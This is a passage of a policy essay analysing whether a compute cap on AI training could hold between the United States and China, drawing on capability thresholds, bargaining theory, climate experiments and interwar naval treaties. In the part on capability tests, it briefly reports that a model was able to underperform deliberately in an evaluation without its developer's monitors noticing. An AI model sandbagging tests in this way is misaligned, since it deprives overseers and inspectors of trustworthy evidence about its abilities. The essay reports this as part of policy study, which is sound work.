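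MIRI's figures measure catch-up progress, meaning how fast the compute needed to repeat an earlier achievement falls. Progress at the frontier may be slower, partly because catch-up can use distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a large one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the compute. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, developers could still learn from much larger models built before the treaty, so the faster catch-up rate would probably apply at first. As the small models approached the capabilities of the old ones, there would be less left to copy and progress should slow. The capabilities attainable under a low cap might therefore rise quickly to the level of existing AI and more slowly beyond it, where the danger is more likely to lie.

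### Whether a cap would slow the drift

A strict cap might reduce these rates. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured improvement came from a few innovations that help more as training runs grow. Replacing an older model design with a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. If so, part of the improvement came from larger runs and would stop if runs stopped growing. The paper's method gives a 2.23-fold improvement a year at 10²³ FLOP. At that rate, the limit would have to fall only to 2 × 10²³ after two years. But Ho warns that the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the result at 10²³ is an extrapolation across five powers of ten. He also thinks much of the improvement comes from better data, which a cap on compute would not prevent.

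*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* is more optimistic. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute for experiments and training also halves the growth rate of the length of task that AI can complete, so a real freeze on both would stop most progress. However, the model excludes the possibility that AI could speed up its own development through software alone, which is one of the main things a low ceiling is meant to prevent.

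The history of past discoveries is less encouraging. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to develop each of 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them could have been developed on eight H100s. MIRI's agreement would allow clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, so a good deal of algorithmic research could continue without inspection.

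For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence. Inspectors would interview researchers, rely on whistleblowers and check that monitored training runs used only approved methods. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Their main worry is sudden advances. By one estimate, the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the usual rate. As soon as developers adopted another advance of that size, a training run at a 10²⁴ limit could achieve what used to take 7.2 × 10²⁴, possibly with little warning.

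The third premise therefore seems to require limiting research as well as compute. Checking what a few thousand researchers are thinking about is much harder than counting chips, and an army has more reason than most employers to keep their ideas secret.

### Ability added after the main run

Pre-training compute is also becoming a worse guide to capability. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Yet GPT-5 scores 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a gap of about a year's progress at the frontier. A limit set just below GPT-4.5's training compute might therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable GPT-5.

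MIRI's separate limit on post-training is meant to deal with this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that adapting a model to a new task typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in pre-training. For a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP, 1 per cent is 10²⁴, ten times MIRI's post-training limit. For a model trained at the new limit of 10²⁴, it is 10²², a tenth of the post-training limit. The post-training limit therefore mainly restricts the largest existing models, and only if inspectors add up successive rounds instead of checking each one separately.

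Compute also adds ability while a model is running. With more of it, a model can reason for longer, or produce many answers from which the user or another program picks the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers straight away might take only 10²⁴ in one that uses more compute at run time. These figures are illustrative, but a hundredfold reduction would equal two years of algorithmic progress on Ho's best guess. The same paper finds that no existing threshold imposes any duty based on compute used at run time.

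A country with nine times the compute could use nine times as much on each difficult problem and get better answers from the same model, so a common run limit would not fully equalise even the quality of the two countries' AI. Aguirre's limit on running speed would partly address this, and a tight quota would do more. MIRI leaves run-time compute largely unrestricted, arguing that controlling it would require more invasive measures.

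### Keeping the models that already exist

MIRI would let everyone keep existing models, because banning them would take away tools that people and companies use every day. If one side's models are better, the treaty would preserve that side's lead.

Without a treaty, a seven-month lead means that China reaches today's American level in seven months, by which time American models have improved. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, Chinese developers could not use as much compute as the best American models took to train. They would have to wait until better algorithms made a permitted run as good as a much larger one. Suppose the best American model took 10²⁶ FLOP with the methods available when the treaty was signed. A run at the limit is a hundred times smaller, so catching up would take about four years if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, or two years if it rises tenfold each year. If the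 ban on research worked perfectly, China would never catch up by this route.

The research ban preserves both the ceiling and the American lead, since better algorithms would otherwise erode them. China could hardly regard the arrangement as neutral, especially as the United States could run its better models on nine times as many chips. The United States also has grounds to object. Scher and colleagues list giving up the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. The United States would keep the lead it had when the agreement was signed but could no longer extend it.

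Letting states keep their old models would also encourage them to rush. If governments expected a cap to take effect in a year or two, each would have a reason to finish its largest training runs first, so the negotiations might speed up the race for a while. Each would also have to worry about models that its rival had trained but not released. Unless both sides registered their models on signing, a state could later train a model in secret and claim it was an old one.

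The parties could remove the inequality by deleting every model above an agreed level, by giving China access to the better ones, or by allowing China one exempt training run to catch up. Deletion is difficult to verify because a model is a file that anyone with access can copy. The other two options would require the United States to help China reach the American level.

### Capability tests as a trigger

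If FLOP are a poor guide, negotiators might prefer to test models and act when one reaches a dangerous level. The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington proposes something like this for American policy. The government would identify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would face incentives to move compute and staff to safety research or to deploying the AI it already had. Such a rule restricts nothing until there is evidence that restrictions are needed, so people who disagree about how fast AI will advance could still accept it.

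Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a policy that defines dangerous levels of capability in advance and requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches one. These cover threats such as cyberattack and biological weapons, which are closer to the danger level than the decisive level, but the policies still show how well developers can recognise any such level.

OpenAI's latest experience is the clearest example. In July 2026, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated OpenAI's newest models "High" for cybersecurity, one level below "Critical". A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out the Critical level for its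 next model, Astra. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of results from a model it had already built.

OpenAI took until 1 September to decide whether Astra had crossed the line. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100 per cent on an existing test of its ability to exploit known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that Astra had seen those flaws in training, so it wrote a new test using 20 flaws that had become known more recently. During this test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Human experts also had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke into both. OpenAI concluded that the model was Critical, and two days later it released Astra with new safeguards and limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

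The policy made OpenAI pause work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and delay parts of the model's development. But the test detected the capability only after it existed, and the company then had to decide what to do with it. Under a treaty between rivals, a state in that position would already have what the treaty was supposed to prevent, and it would know this before anyone else.

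Some thresholds are harder to recognise, even after they have been crossed. Anthropic (2026) found preset levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests for biological risk, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available before such studies finish. Anthropic adds that its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking others to act. Two governments that distrust each other would presumably find it even harder to agree on whether a threshold had been crossed.

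Automated AI research matters more to the balance between states because it could turn a short lead into a long one, but few existing tests can still measure progress in it. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers. The model had reached the top of the scale on most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Webull reported that in August 2026 Anthropic still judged that AI had not doubled the speed of its research, but was less confident than before because more of its tests had stopped registering improvements.

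OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement has a different weakness. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a forum post, criticizes one of its criteria for applying only after progress has been five times as fast as usual for several months. The author estimates that about three years' worth of progress would accumulate before the criterion was met, which is much more than the United States' current lead.

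Outside measurements could help, but they too are slow or unreliable. Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test whether their scale could detect a doubling in the speed of AI progress. Detection usually took two or three months, and the method raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of cases where there was no acceleration. Measurements from real data conflict. IFP notes that Anthropic's own measurements put its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

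Tests might work better combined with a run limit. The parties could start with a low limit and raise it only after models trained at that limit had passed. The link that Ho and colleagues measured between training compute and capability would give the parties some idea of how much capability each increase could add, though new algorithms could make the gain larger than planned. The tests would also have to cover what a model can do when experts use it, because a state would employ experts. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises company thresholds for leaving unclear whether they assume a novice or an expert attacker.

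Companies at least want their own tests to give accurate results, but a government under a treaty might want its model to fail. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when told to underperform in an evaluation, could do so without the company's monitors noticing. Foreign inspectors, with less access than OpenAI, would probably be worse at detecting this. They could trust a test in which a model carried out an attack, but if the model failed, they would not know whether it lacked the ability or had been told to hide it.

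## How disagreement over the level revives the fear

Under the fourth premise, both governments believe that the cap holds AI below the decisive level and will continue to. According to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI told Fortune in September that a deal would be "like a one-page document". A document that short could state a limit in FLOP, but both governments would also have to trust that the limit would keep AI below the decisive level. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain*, observes that the two governments can't yet agree on which AI risks are the most serious.

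### A three per cent doubt

A government may refuse a cap just because it thinks the cap might be too high. Suppose a deal is worth 3 to the weaker state, but that it would lose 100 if the cap were above the decisive level, because it would be behind its rival. If it puts the chance that the cap is too high at q, the deal is worth 3 − 100q on average, so it refuses once q passes 3 per cent. For example, it would refuse if it were 95 per cent sure that the cap was safe, since q would be 5 per cent.

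More generally, the weaker state refuses when q is greater than its gain from the deal divided by its loss from being second. A narrower ratio makes second place less costly, so the state can tolerate more doubt:

| Loss from being second above the decisive level | Highest chance of a cap set too high that the weaker state accepts |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 20 | 15% |
| 5 | 60% |

Some invented numbers illustrate how an argument about the level turns into one about the ratio. Suppose Washington puts the chance that the cap is too high at 1 per cent and Beijing puts it at 5 per cent. They could argue over the evidence for years, or they could agree on a ratio that cuts Beijing's loss to less than 60, and Beijing would sign without changing its estimate. Beijing would therefore ask for that ratio, much as Japan claimed 70 per cent of American naval strength between the world wars.

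Negotiators could lower the cap instead, but that may also make the deal less valuable. If a tighter cap reduced Beijing's doubt from 5 to 2 per cent but lost business cut its gain from 3 to 1, the break-even point would fall to 1 per cent. Beijing would still refuse, because its doubt would remain above that point.

The calculation so far holds only if the weaker state is safe when it refuses a cap. But in an open race, compute might pass the decisive level while that state is still behind. If it puts the chance of that at 20 per cent, its expected loss from refusing is 20, and it should accept a cap with up to a 23 per cent chance of being too high. A state that expects to lose the race should therefore accept a much riskier cap than one that expects to catch up.

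### Why assurances carry little weight

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when both would do better to settle. Much of his answer also applies to states that would both gain from a cap. He gives three reasons why two governments might disagree about who would win a war. Emotion may bias them, the problem may be so complex that analysts with the same information reach different answers, or one government may know something the other doesn't. Only the third is fully rational by the usual definition, which holds that rational people with the same information reach the same conclusions.

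Two rational governments could then settle the disagreement by sharing what they know, but each has reasons not to. As Fearon explains, a state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or hide it so that its rival can't prepare. With compute, the United States, as the leading state, has run the largest experiments and has unpublished methods, so it probably knows best what a given number of FLOP can do. It also has a motive to understate this and call the cap safe even if it isn't, because a rival that thinks the cap is safe will settle for a smaller quota.

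Fearon proves a version of this point in a model where one state can announce what it would fight for before the other decides how much to demand. If the first state loses nothing by making the announcement, the other makes the same demand whatever it hears, because the first state would always say whatever worked best. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military action against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings had little effect.

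The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 is a closer parallel, because the two sides disagreed about capability. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. Japan's chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. Russia refused to compromise because it believed Japan wouldn't dare attack.

Japan would have had to prove that it was stronger than its rival believed. A leading AI power would have the harder task of proving that its permitted compute could do less than its rival feared. It would have to show its best methods failing on that compute, which would reveal those methods, and the rival could still suspect it of holding back better ones.

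Complexity may cause more disagreement about AI than private information does. Specialists publish their data and methods, yet their estimates of the yearly gain from better algorithms range from about twofold to sixtyfold. Two honest governments could easily stay a few percentage points apart, which is enough to stop the deal in the example.

Beijing's objections would be just as hard for Washington to interpret. Fearon points out in his later article on bargaining that negotiators usually don't know the least the other side would accept, which makes bluffing possible. Beijing could exaggerate its fear to get a larger quota, so Washington might dismiss real alarm as haggling.

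Honesty would not remove every doubt either. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and puts more weight on his other main cause of war, that states can't bind themselves to keep a bargain. Even if Washington convinced Beijing that the cap was safe today, it could not guarantee that a later president would keep lowering the limit as algorithms improved.

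### What a refusal to share equally would reveal

In Fearon's theory, a costly signal is informative if a state with less resolve or capability might not want to send it. An offer of equal quotas could work similarly, because a leader who is sure that the cap makes the ratio unimportant gives up little security by making it, while one who knows that the cap is too high gives up a possible decisive advantage. If Washington said the ratio didn't matter and then refused to equalise it, Beijing would have some reason to doubt the assurance. Fearon does not discuss compute, and nobody in this literature seems to have made this argument, but it follows from his reasoning.

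The strength of this evidence depends on how often an honest leader would refuse too. Suppose Beijing starts with a 2 per cent suspicion that the cap is too high and that Washington knows it. That is low enough for Beijing to sign. Suppose it also thinks that a leader with such knowledge would refuse equality 95 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives its suspicion after a refusal:

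| Chance that an honest leader would refuse as well | Beijing's suspicion after a refusal |
|---|---|
| 20% | 8.8% |
| 60% | 3.1% |
| 90% | 2.1% |

In the first two cases the refusal alone pushes Beijing past its 3 per cent limit. In the third it barely changes Beijing's view.

The third case seems the most realistic, because an honest American government would have strong reasons to refuse equal quotas at China's present level. American companies use their compute partly to serve a huge number of customers, and Colin Kahl's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) notes that they plan to spend trillions of dollars on chips, data centres and energy. The quotas would leave most of that equipment idle, and no government is likely to accept that just to prove its sincerity. A government that refused might also be holding out for better terms.

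Fear of cheating is another reason. The American security think tank NIPP (2026) argues that Beijing favours international arms control on AI partly because it "intends to cheat". Someone who believes this would want to keep a large lead under any cap.

Beijing would find some of these reasons more reassuring than others. Concern about lost revenue has nothing to do with coercion, but a leader who wants spare chips in case the treaty collapses or a rival cheats is admitting that they would be useful in a contest. Beijing could try to tell these motives apart by asking for less than equality, such as a promise that the surplus chips will serve only civilian customers. A leader who cared only about revenue could agree to that, though inspectors would struggle to verify compliance.

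Washington could draw the same inference about Beijing. A government that trusted the cap would need equal quotas less, so a Chinese demand for them might suggest that Beijing thinks a lead could still be decisive. China has its own innocent reasons to want equal quotas, including growth and prestige. Still, each government's position on the ratio of quotas could make the other more suspicious about the level of the cap.

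### Experiments with a hidden threshold

Research on climate negotiations offers some experimental evidence of how groups behave when they don't know where a danger begins. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 German students play a game in groups of ten, with ten groups playing each of four versions. They did not tell the students that the game was about the climate.

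Each player could contribute up to 20 poker chips to the group. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each member €0.05, but if the group fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. Before contributing, the players proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, neither of which was binding.

When the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of the ten groups reached it. When they knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten did. When the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, every group suffered the loss, whether or not the size of the loss was also uncertain.

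Uncertainty about the threshold also made players less likely to keep their promises. They proposed higher targets, 166 chips on average against 152 with a known threshold, and pledged slightly more. Yet the average group contributed only 77 chips instead of 151. Under uncertainty, 82 per cent of players gave less than they had pledged, whereas 98 per cent gave at least that much when the threshold was known.

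The incentives explain the difference. If the threshold is 150 and the other nine players give 15 chips each, the tenth can pay €6 for 15 chips and save everyone, including itself, from the loss. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, each extra chip within that range reduces the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. That chip is worth €0.20 to its buyer, €0.15 from the lower risk and €0.05 from the return, but an expensive chip costs €1.

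In a second paper, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg calculated how narrow the range would have to be for cooperation to pay. If it is w chips wide, each extra chip is worth 15/w + 0.05 euros to its buyer, which is more than €1 only when w is less than 15.8. They compared five ranges, all centred on 150, with 100 students in each:

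| Possible threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row still had at least a 30 per cent chance of escaping. Cooperation therefore broke down between ranges of 10 and 20 chips, as the calculation predicted. The first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that they probably come from the same groups, and they should not count as independent confirmation.

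These experiments fit the danger level better than the decisive level. Crossing the threshold hurt every player equally, whereas a state that crossed the decisive level alone would gain at its rival's expense. The students were tempted to let others pay for everyone's safety, but had no reason to fear that another player would overpower them. The finding about pledges is more relevant to the fourth premise. Once players were unsure where the threshold was, few kept their promises, even though they could all have gained by cooperating.

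Two states might do better than ten students, because they deal with each other repeatedly and can inspect and retaliate, while each group of students played only once for real. Having fewer players would not help by itself, since the number of players does not appear in the formula for the dividing line. The students also had a great advantage over governments, because they all knew the odds and watched a spinning wheel on a computer pick the threshold. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) notes that earlier experiments modelled uncertainty as a known probability in this way. The United States and China have no agreed odds for the decisive level, and one of them may know more about it than the other.

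The formula also gives some hope. If the loss were €150 instead of €15, cooperation would be worthwhile even with a range 158 chips wide, wider than any Barrett and Dannenberg tried. Governments that feared an AI catastrophe enough might therefore keep to a cap even if they were very unsure where the danger begins. A later study, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, reports that people cooperate more when the threshold is uncertain than when there is none.

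### Frontier models or wide adoption

The students at least agreed about what they were trying to avoid, whereas the American and Chinese governments seem to disagree about what kind of lead in AI would be decisive. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes their strategies as "different theories of how AI competition is won". It says the United States is betting that the most capable models will bring an unassailable strategic advantage, while China is betting on rapid adoption across its economy, cheap models that other countries will use, and AI in physical systems.

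American official language fits the first description. In July 2025 the Trump administration called its AI plan "Winning the AI Race", and Kahl criticises it for treating the contest as having a single finish line. He expects the United States to keep its lead in advanced AI services while China gains ground in applying AI to machines, factories and infrastructure. He and Mitre count at least five races, including races to bring AI into national security organisations and the economy (Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*).

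The current American debate about export controls also focuses on the frontier. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2 December 2026) puts recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, at the centre of that debate. If self-improvement works, a small lead in models could grow by itself, and adoption would matter much less.

But not all Americans hold the frontier theory. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, who told a House subcommittee that victory goes to the country that integrates new technology into war-fighting fastest. His company sold AI services to the Pentagon, so he had an interest in that conclusion. The Lowy Institute quotes an analyst who rejects the idea of a decisive strategic advantage and thinks China might do better than the United States once compute is no longer the main bottleneck.

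Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in September that an AI lead would let China "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replies that drones also require minerals, factories, engineers and organised military units. He thinks a lead matters only if it lets one country do something to its rival that the rival can't counter. Neither the frontier theory nor the adoption theory specifies when a lead reaches that point.

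The two theories would lead the governments to judge the same cap differently. If Beijing believes that adoption decides the contest, a common run limit would do little to reassure it, because the United States could still run far more copies of the permitted models. Washington might complain that the limit held back its best models while China kept putting AI into its factories. Each could sincerely believe that the cap left the other's more dangerous advantage in place.

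Different beliefs can also help negotiators, because each side can give way on what it values less. Beijing might accept a smaller share of research compute in exchange for a more equal share of the compute that runs finished models. But if one side's belief is wrong, it will have traded away the decisive asset for too little. Each side might also grow suspicious if the other agreed too readily.

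### Whether Beijing shares the fear

It is unclear how many Chinese officials worry about a decisive advantage. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay against American chip controls, says that the idea guides officials in Washington, and that officials in Beijing know of the idea but have probably not considered all its implications. If so, Beijing may still put the chance of being overpowered quite low, which would make it more willing to accept a cap than the calculation above suggests.

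That could change, partly because of what Americans say. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, argue that Chinese reactions depend on how the United States describes its aims. They did not think Beijing yet saw American AI as a threat to Communist Party rule, but warned that it might if Washington pursued AI mainly for military supremacy. When Amodei tells Americans that the leader in AI could dominate its rivals, Chinese readers can apply the same argument to an American lead.

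The Cairo Review essay's main concern is the period when companies are getting close to very powerful AI. Neither government would know how near the other was, and a government that thought it was behind might consider attacking data centres. A cap set just below one government's estimate of the decisive level might be above the other's, which could create similar doubts and make them last.

Chinese commentary already treats American proposals with suspicion. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reports that Chinese experts think American calls to slow AI down and American refusals to stop it are both meant to contain China and preserve American technological dominance. The article appeared in Global Times, a state-run newspaper, so it is better evidence of the official line than of what Chinese leaders privately believe. Still, a cap that Washington declared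 safe would probably meet the same suspicion.

### The objection to second place

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it "permanently in second place". They conclude that the United States must be ready to use the threat of throttling to secure a mutual deal.

Barrett and Dannenberg likewise recommend strategic enforcement where the threshold is too uncertain for fear alone to make countries comply. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer with the help of trade restrictions. If a threat meant that China would lose 5 by refusing the cap, it should accept up to an 8 per cent chance that the cap is too high, instead of 3 per cent. But the threat also shows that the stronger state will use its advantage to get its way. If this led Beijing to double its estimate of the loss from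 coming second, from 100 to 200, the highest chance it should accept would fall to 4 per cent.

China's attitude to nuclear arms control suggests that being in second place is a disadvantage wherever the decisive level lies. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, in *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe*, writes that Beijing has consistently refused to negotiate over its nuclear forces and believes that a stronger arsenal will make American officials treat China as a peer and avoid challenging its core interests. After the last nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia expired in February 2026, Trump proposed a new agreement that would include China. Zhao said that Beijing had little incentive to agree (The Star's *US unlikely to convince China to join new nuclear arms control agreement* (2026)).

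If Beijing thinks about compute the same way, it will want to build up first and negotiate later, even if it is certain the cap is safe. But waiting may not bring China any closer to parity in compute, because the United States controls access to many of the best AI chips, whereas China can build more warheads whenever it likes. Beijing has also agreed to a regular dialogue on AI, although it still refuses nuclear talks.

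Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, heard a related worry in Beijing. In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), he recalls that the Chinese advisers, laboratory directors and strategists he met complained about export controls, limits on renting compute abroad and the blacklisting of companies, then asked to discuss managing risk instead of competition. Beall remarked to one of them that the United States and the Soviet Union had needed more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. The person replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is one remark by an unnamed person, and Beall retells it while arguing that American pressure works. But someone who draws that lesson from the Cold War would worry less about whether a cap was safe when signed than about where decades of agreements with a stronger rival might lead.

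## Three arms limits that tried to deny a decisive edge

Governments have tried before to hold weapons at a level where nobody could win outright. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped battleships. Fifty years later, the United States and the Soviet Union capped their nuclear missile launchers in SALT I, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, and their missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. In each case, negotiators counted something they could measure, such as tonnage or launchers, and hoped it tracked the ability to win a war. All three treaties had a powerful critic who thought the negotiators had set the limit in the wrong place.

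### Battleships at ten to six

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building huge battleships that strained their budgets. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that all three stop building and scrap much of what they had. The *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (printed 1924) allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy got 175,000 tons each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns wider than 16 inches. The same ratio between the United States, Britain and Japan applied to aircraft carriers.

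Hughes based the ratio on the fleets as they stood, including the finished part of ships under construction, rather than on what each country needed. He explained in a US State Department telegram that November, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, that this put Japan's share closer to 50 per cent of America's than 60, so he considered his offer generous. He thought that arguing from national needs would soon lead governments back to competitive building. Applying the same rule to compute in 2026 would fix the ratio at about nine to one.

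### Why Japan wanted 70 per cent

The Japanese navy had believed since 1907 that it needed 70 per cent of American strength. The historian Sadao Asada explains why in a chapter of Goldstein and Maurer (1994), *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*. Japanese planners assumed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need to be at least 50 per cent stronger than the defenders, so a defender with more than two-thirds of the attacker's strength would be safe. The American fleet would be 43 per cent larger than Japan's if Japan had 70 per cent of its strength, but 67 per cent larger if Japan had only 60 per cent. The planners therefore believed that those ten points would decide whether Japan won or lost.

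American officers used a different rule and reached much the same answer. *American Calculations of Battleline Strength, 1941-2* (Zimm, 2009) reports that they assumed a fleet lost 10 per cent of its effectiveness for every 1,000 nautical miles it operated from its main base, because of fouled hulls, poor maintenance, low morale and attacks on the way. A fleet of ten units would therefore arrive in the western Pacific, 3,000 nautical miles from its base, with the strength of seven.

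| Japanese share of American strength | American lead at the start | American lead after crossing 3,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | 17% |
| 67% | 50% | 5% |
| 70% | 43% | 0 |

The two navies therefore agreed fairly closely about where the decisive edge lay. Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, the chief naval expert in Japan's delegation, remarked that planners who start from the same premises and reliable data will reach identical conclusions, and that this was precisely why America tried to impose 60 per cent and Japan insisted on 70. No ratio could satisfy both, because the United States wanted to be able to relieve the Philippines, which it then ruled, and Japan wanted to be able to prevent that.

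This is a problem for the fourth premise of the argument for a low ceiling, which concerns belief. Shared beliefs about military strength did not settle the naval dispute, because the treaty capped the ratio between the fleets, and that ratio was the edge in dispute. A lower total would not have helped, because the Japanese rule depended only on relative strength, as in Hirshleifer's ratio form. Fleets of 52,500 and 31,500 tons would have worried the admirals as much as fleets ten times the size.

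### What made 60 per cent acceptable

Japan's chief delegate, the navy minister Kato Tomosaburo, agreed with his subordinate that Japan was entitled to 70 per cent, but his outlook was different. He had told a parliamentary committee in 1919 that Japan could not keep up with the United States in a building race, and he thought avoiding war with America mattered more to Japan's defence than haggling over fleets. He worried more about American bases in the Philippines and Guam than about the ratio.

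Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation* quotes at length the minutes of a meeting on 2 December 1921, which American officials reread in 1936. At the meeting, Kato asked Hughes and the British delegate, Arthur Balfour, to help him justify 60 per cent to the Japanese public. He said that news of American fortifications in the Pacific always caused alarm in Japan, so a promise to build no more would help greatly. Hughes agreed to consider it only as part of a general settlement that included the American ratio.

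The result was Article XIX, which froze fortifications and naval bases across much of the western Pacific. For the United States, the freeze covered the Philippines, Guam and the Aleutians, but not Hawaii. Britain could not strengthen Hong Kong but could still build at Singapore, which lay west of the area covered. Japan accepted the freeze on its outlying islands, from the Kuriles in the north to Formosa (now Taiwan) in the south.

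By the American rule of thumb, a first-class base within 1,000 miles of the likely battle would have let the American fleet arrive with the strength of nine units instead of seven, against Japan's six. That would have been a lead of exactly 50 per cent, the superiority that Japanese planners thought an attacker needed. The freeze kept the lead at 17 per cent. As the U.S. Naval Institute observes, an advancing American fleet would be weaker without forward bases where it could replenish.

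At least one American naval critic thought Japan had got the better of the deal. *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922, reprinted by Teaching American History) argues that the Japanese came with a plan whose results went far beyond the ratio, and dismisses the quarrel over 60 or 70 per cent as "a cloud of dust". The United States may have given up less than this implies. At the 1936 meeting that Pell recorded, Admiral William Standley pointed out that the United States had held the Philippines for 38 years without fortifying them, and an army general called the islands indefensible.

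Together, the tonnage limits and the freeze came close to denying either navy a decisive edge, which is the aim of a low compute ceiling. Asada writes that the treaty made it infeasible for either navy to attack across the Pacific. Zimm reports that American officers considered even their 17 per cent lead barely adequate, and that in their war games a direct dash to the Philippines could end in disaster.

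### The dispute that outlived the treaty

Many Japanese officers never accepted this. On the day Japan agreed to 60 per cent, witnesses saw Kato Kanji in tears, shouting, "As far as I am concerned, war with America starts now." He objected partly out of fear, but also because he believed a sovereign nation had a right to full equality. To him, 70 per cent was already a concession, and even a treaty that made Japan perfectly safe would not have resolved that objection.

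Kato Tomosaburo died in 1923, and his opponents gained ground. That year's national defence policy named the United States as the most likely enemy and called a clash inevitable. The navy trained relentlessly to make up for its smaller numbers, often at night without lights, and in August 1927 a double collision of four cruisers caused 120 casualties. The navy also planned to wear down the American fleet with submarines and other light forces before the main battle. According to Zimm, this plan never worked in Japanese war games, because the attackers could not find the American fleet and predict its route in time. Both navies thus had reason, from their own exercises, to think they might lose, and each prepared accordingly.

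Competition meanwhile moved to cruisers, which the treaty restricted to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit in number. Japanese planners came to see these heavy cruisers as almost equivalent to capital ships, because they had the speed and range to reach a distant American fleet. At a conference in Geneva in 1927, the American admiral Hilary Jones said privately that 50 per cent of American strength would practically give Japan parity in its own waters, so 60 per cent was already too generous. Japanese and British delegates worked out a compromise that would have given Japan 68.7 per cent of American tonnage in cruisers, destroyers and submarines combined. Tokyo rejected it because it fell 1.3 points short of 70 per cent, and the conference collapsed over a separate quarrel between Britain and the United States.

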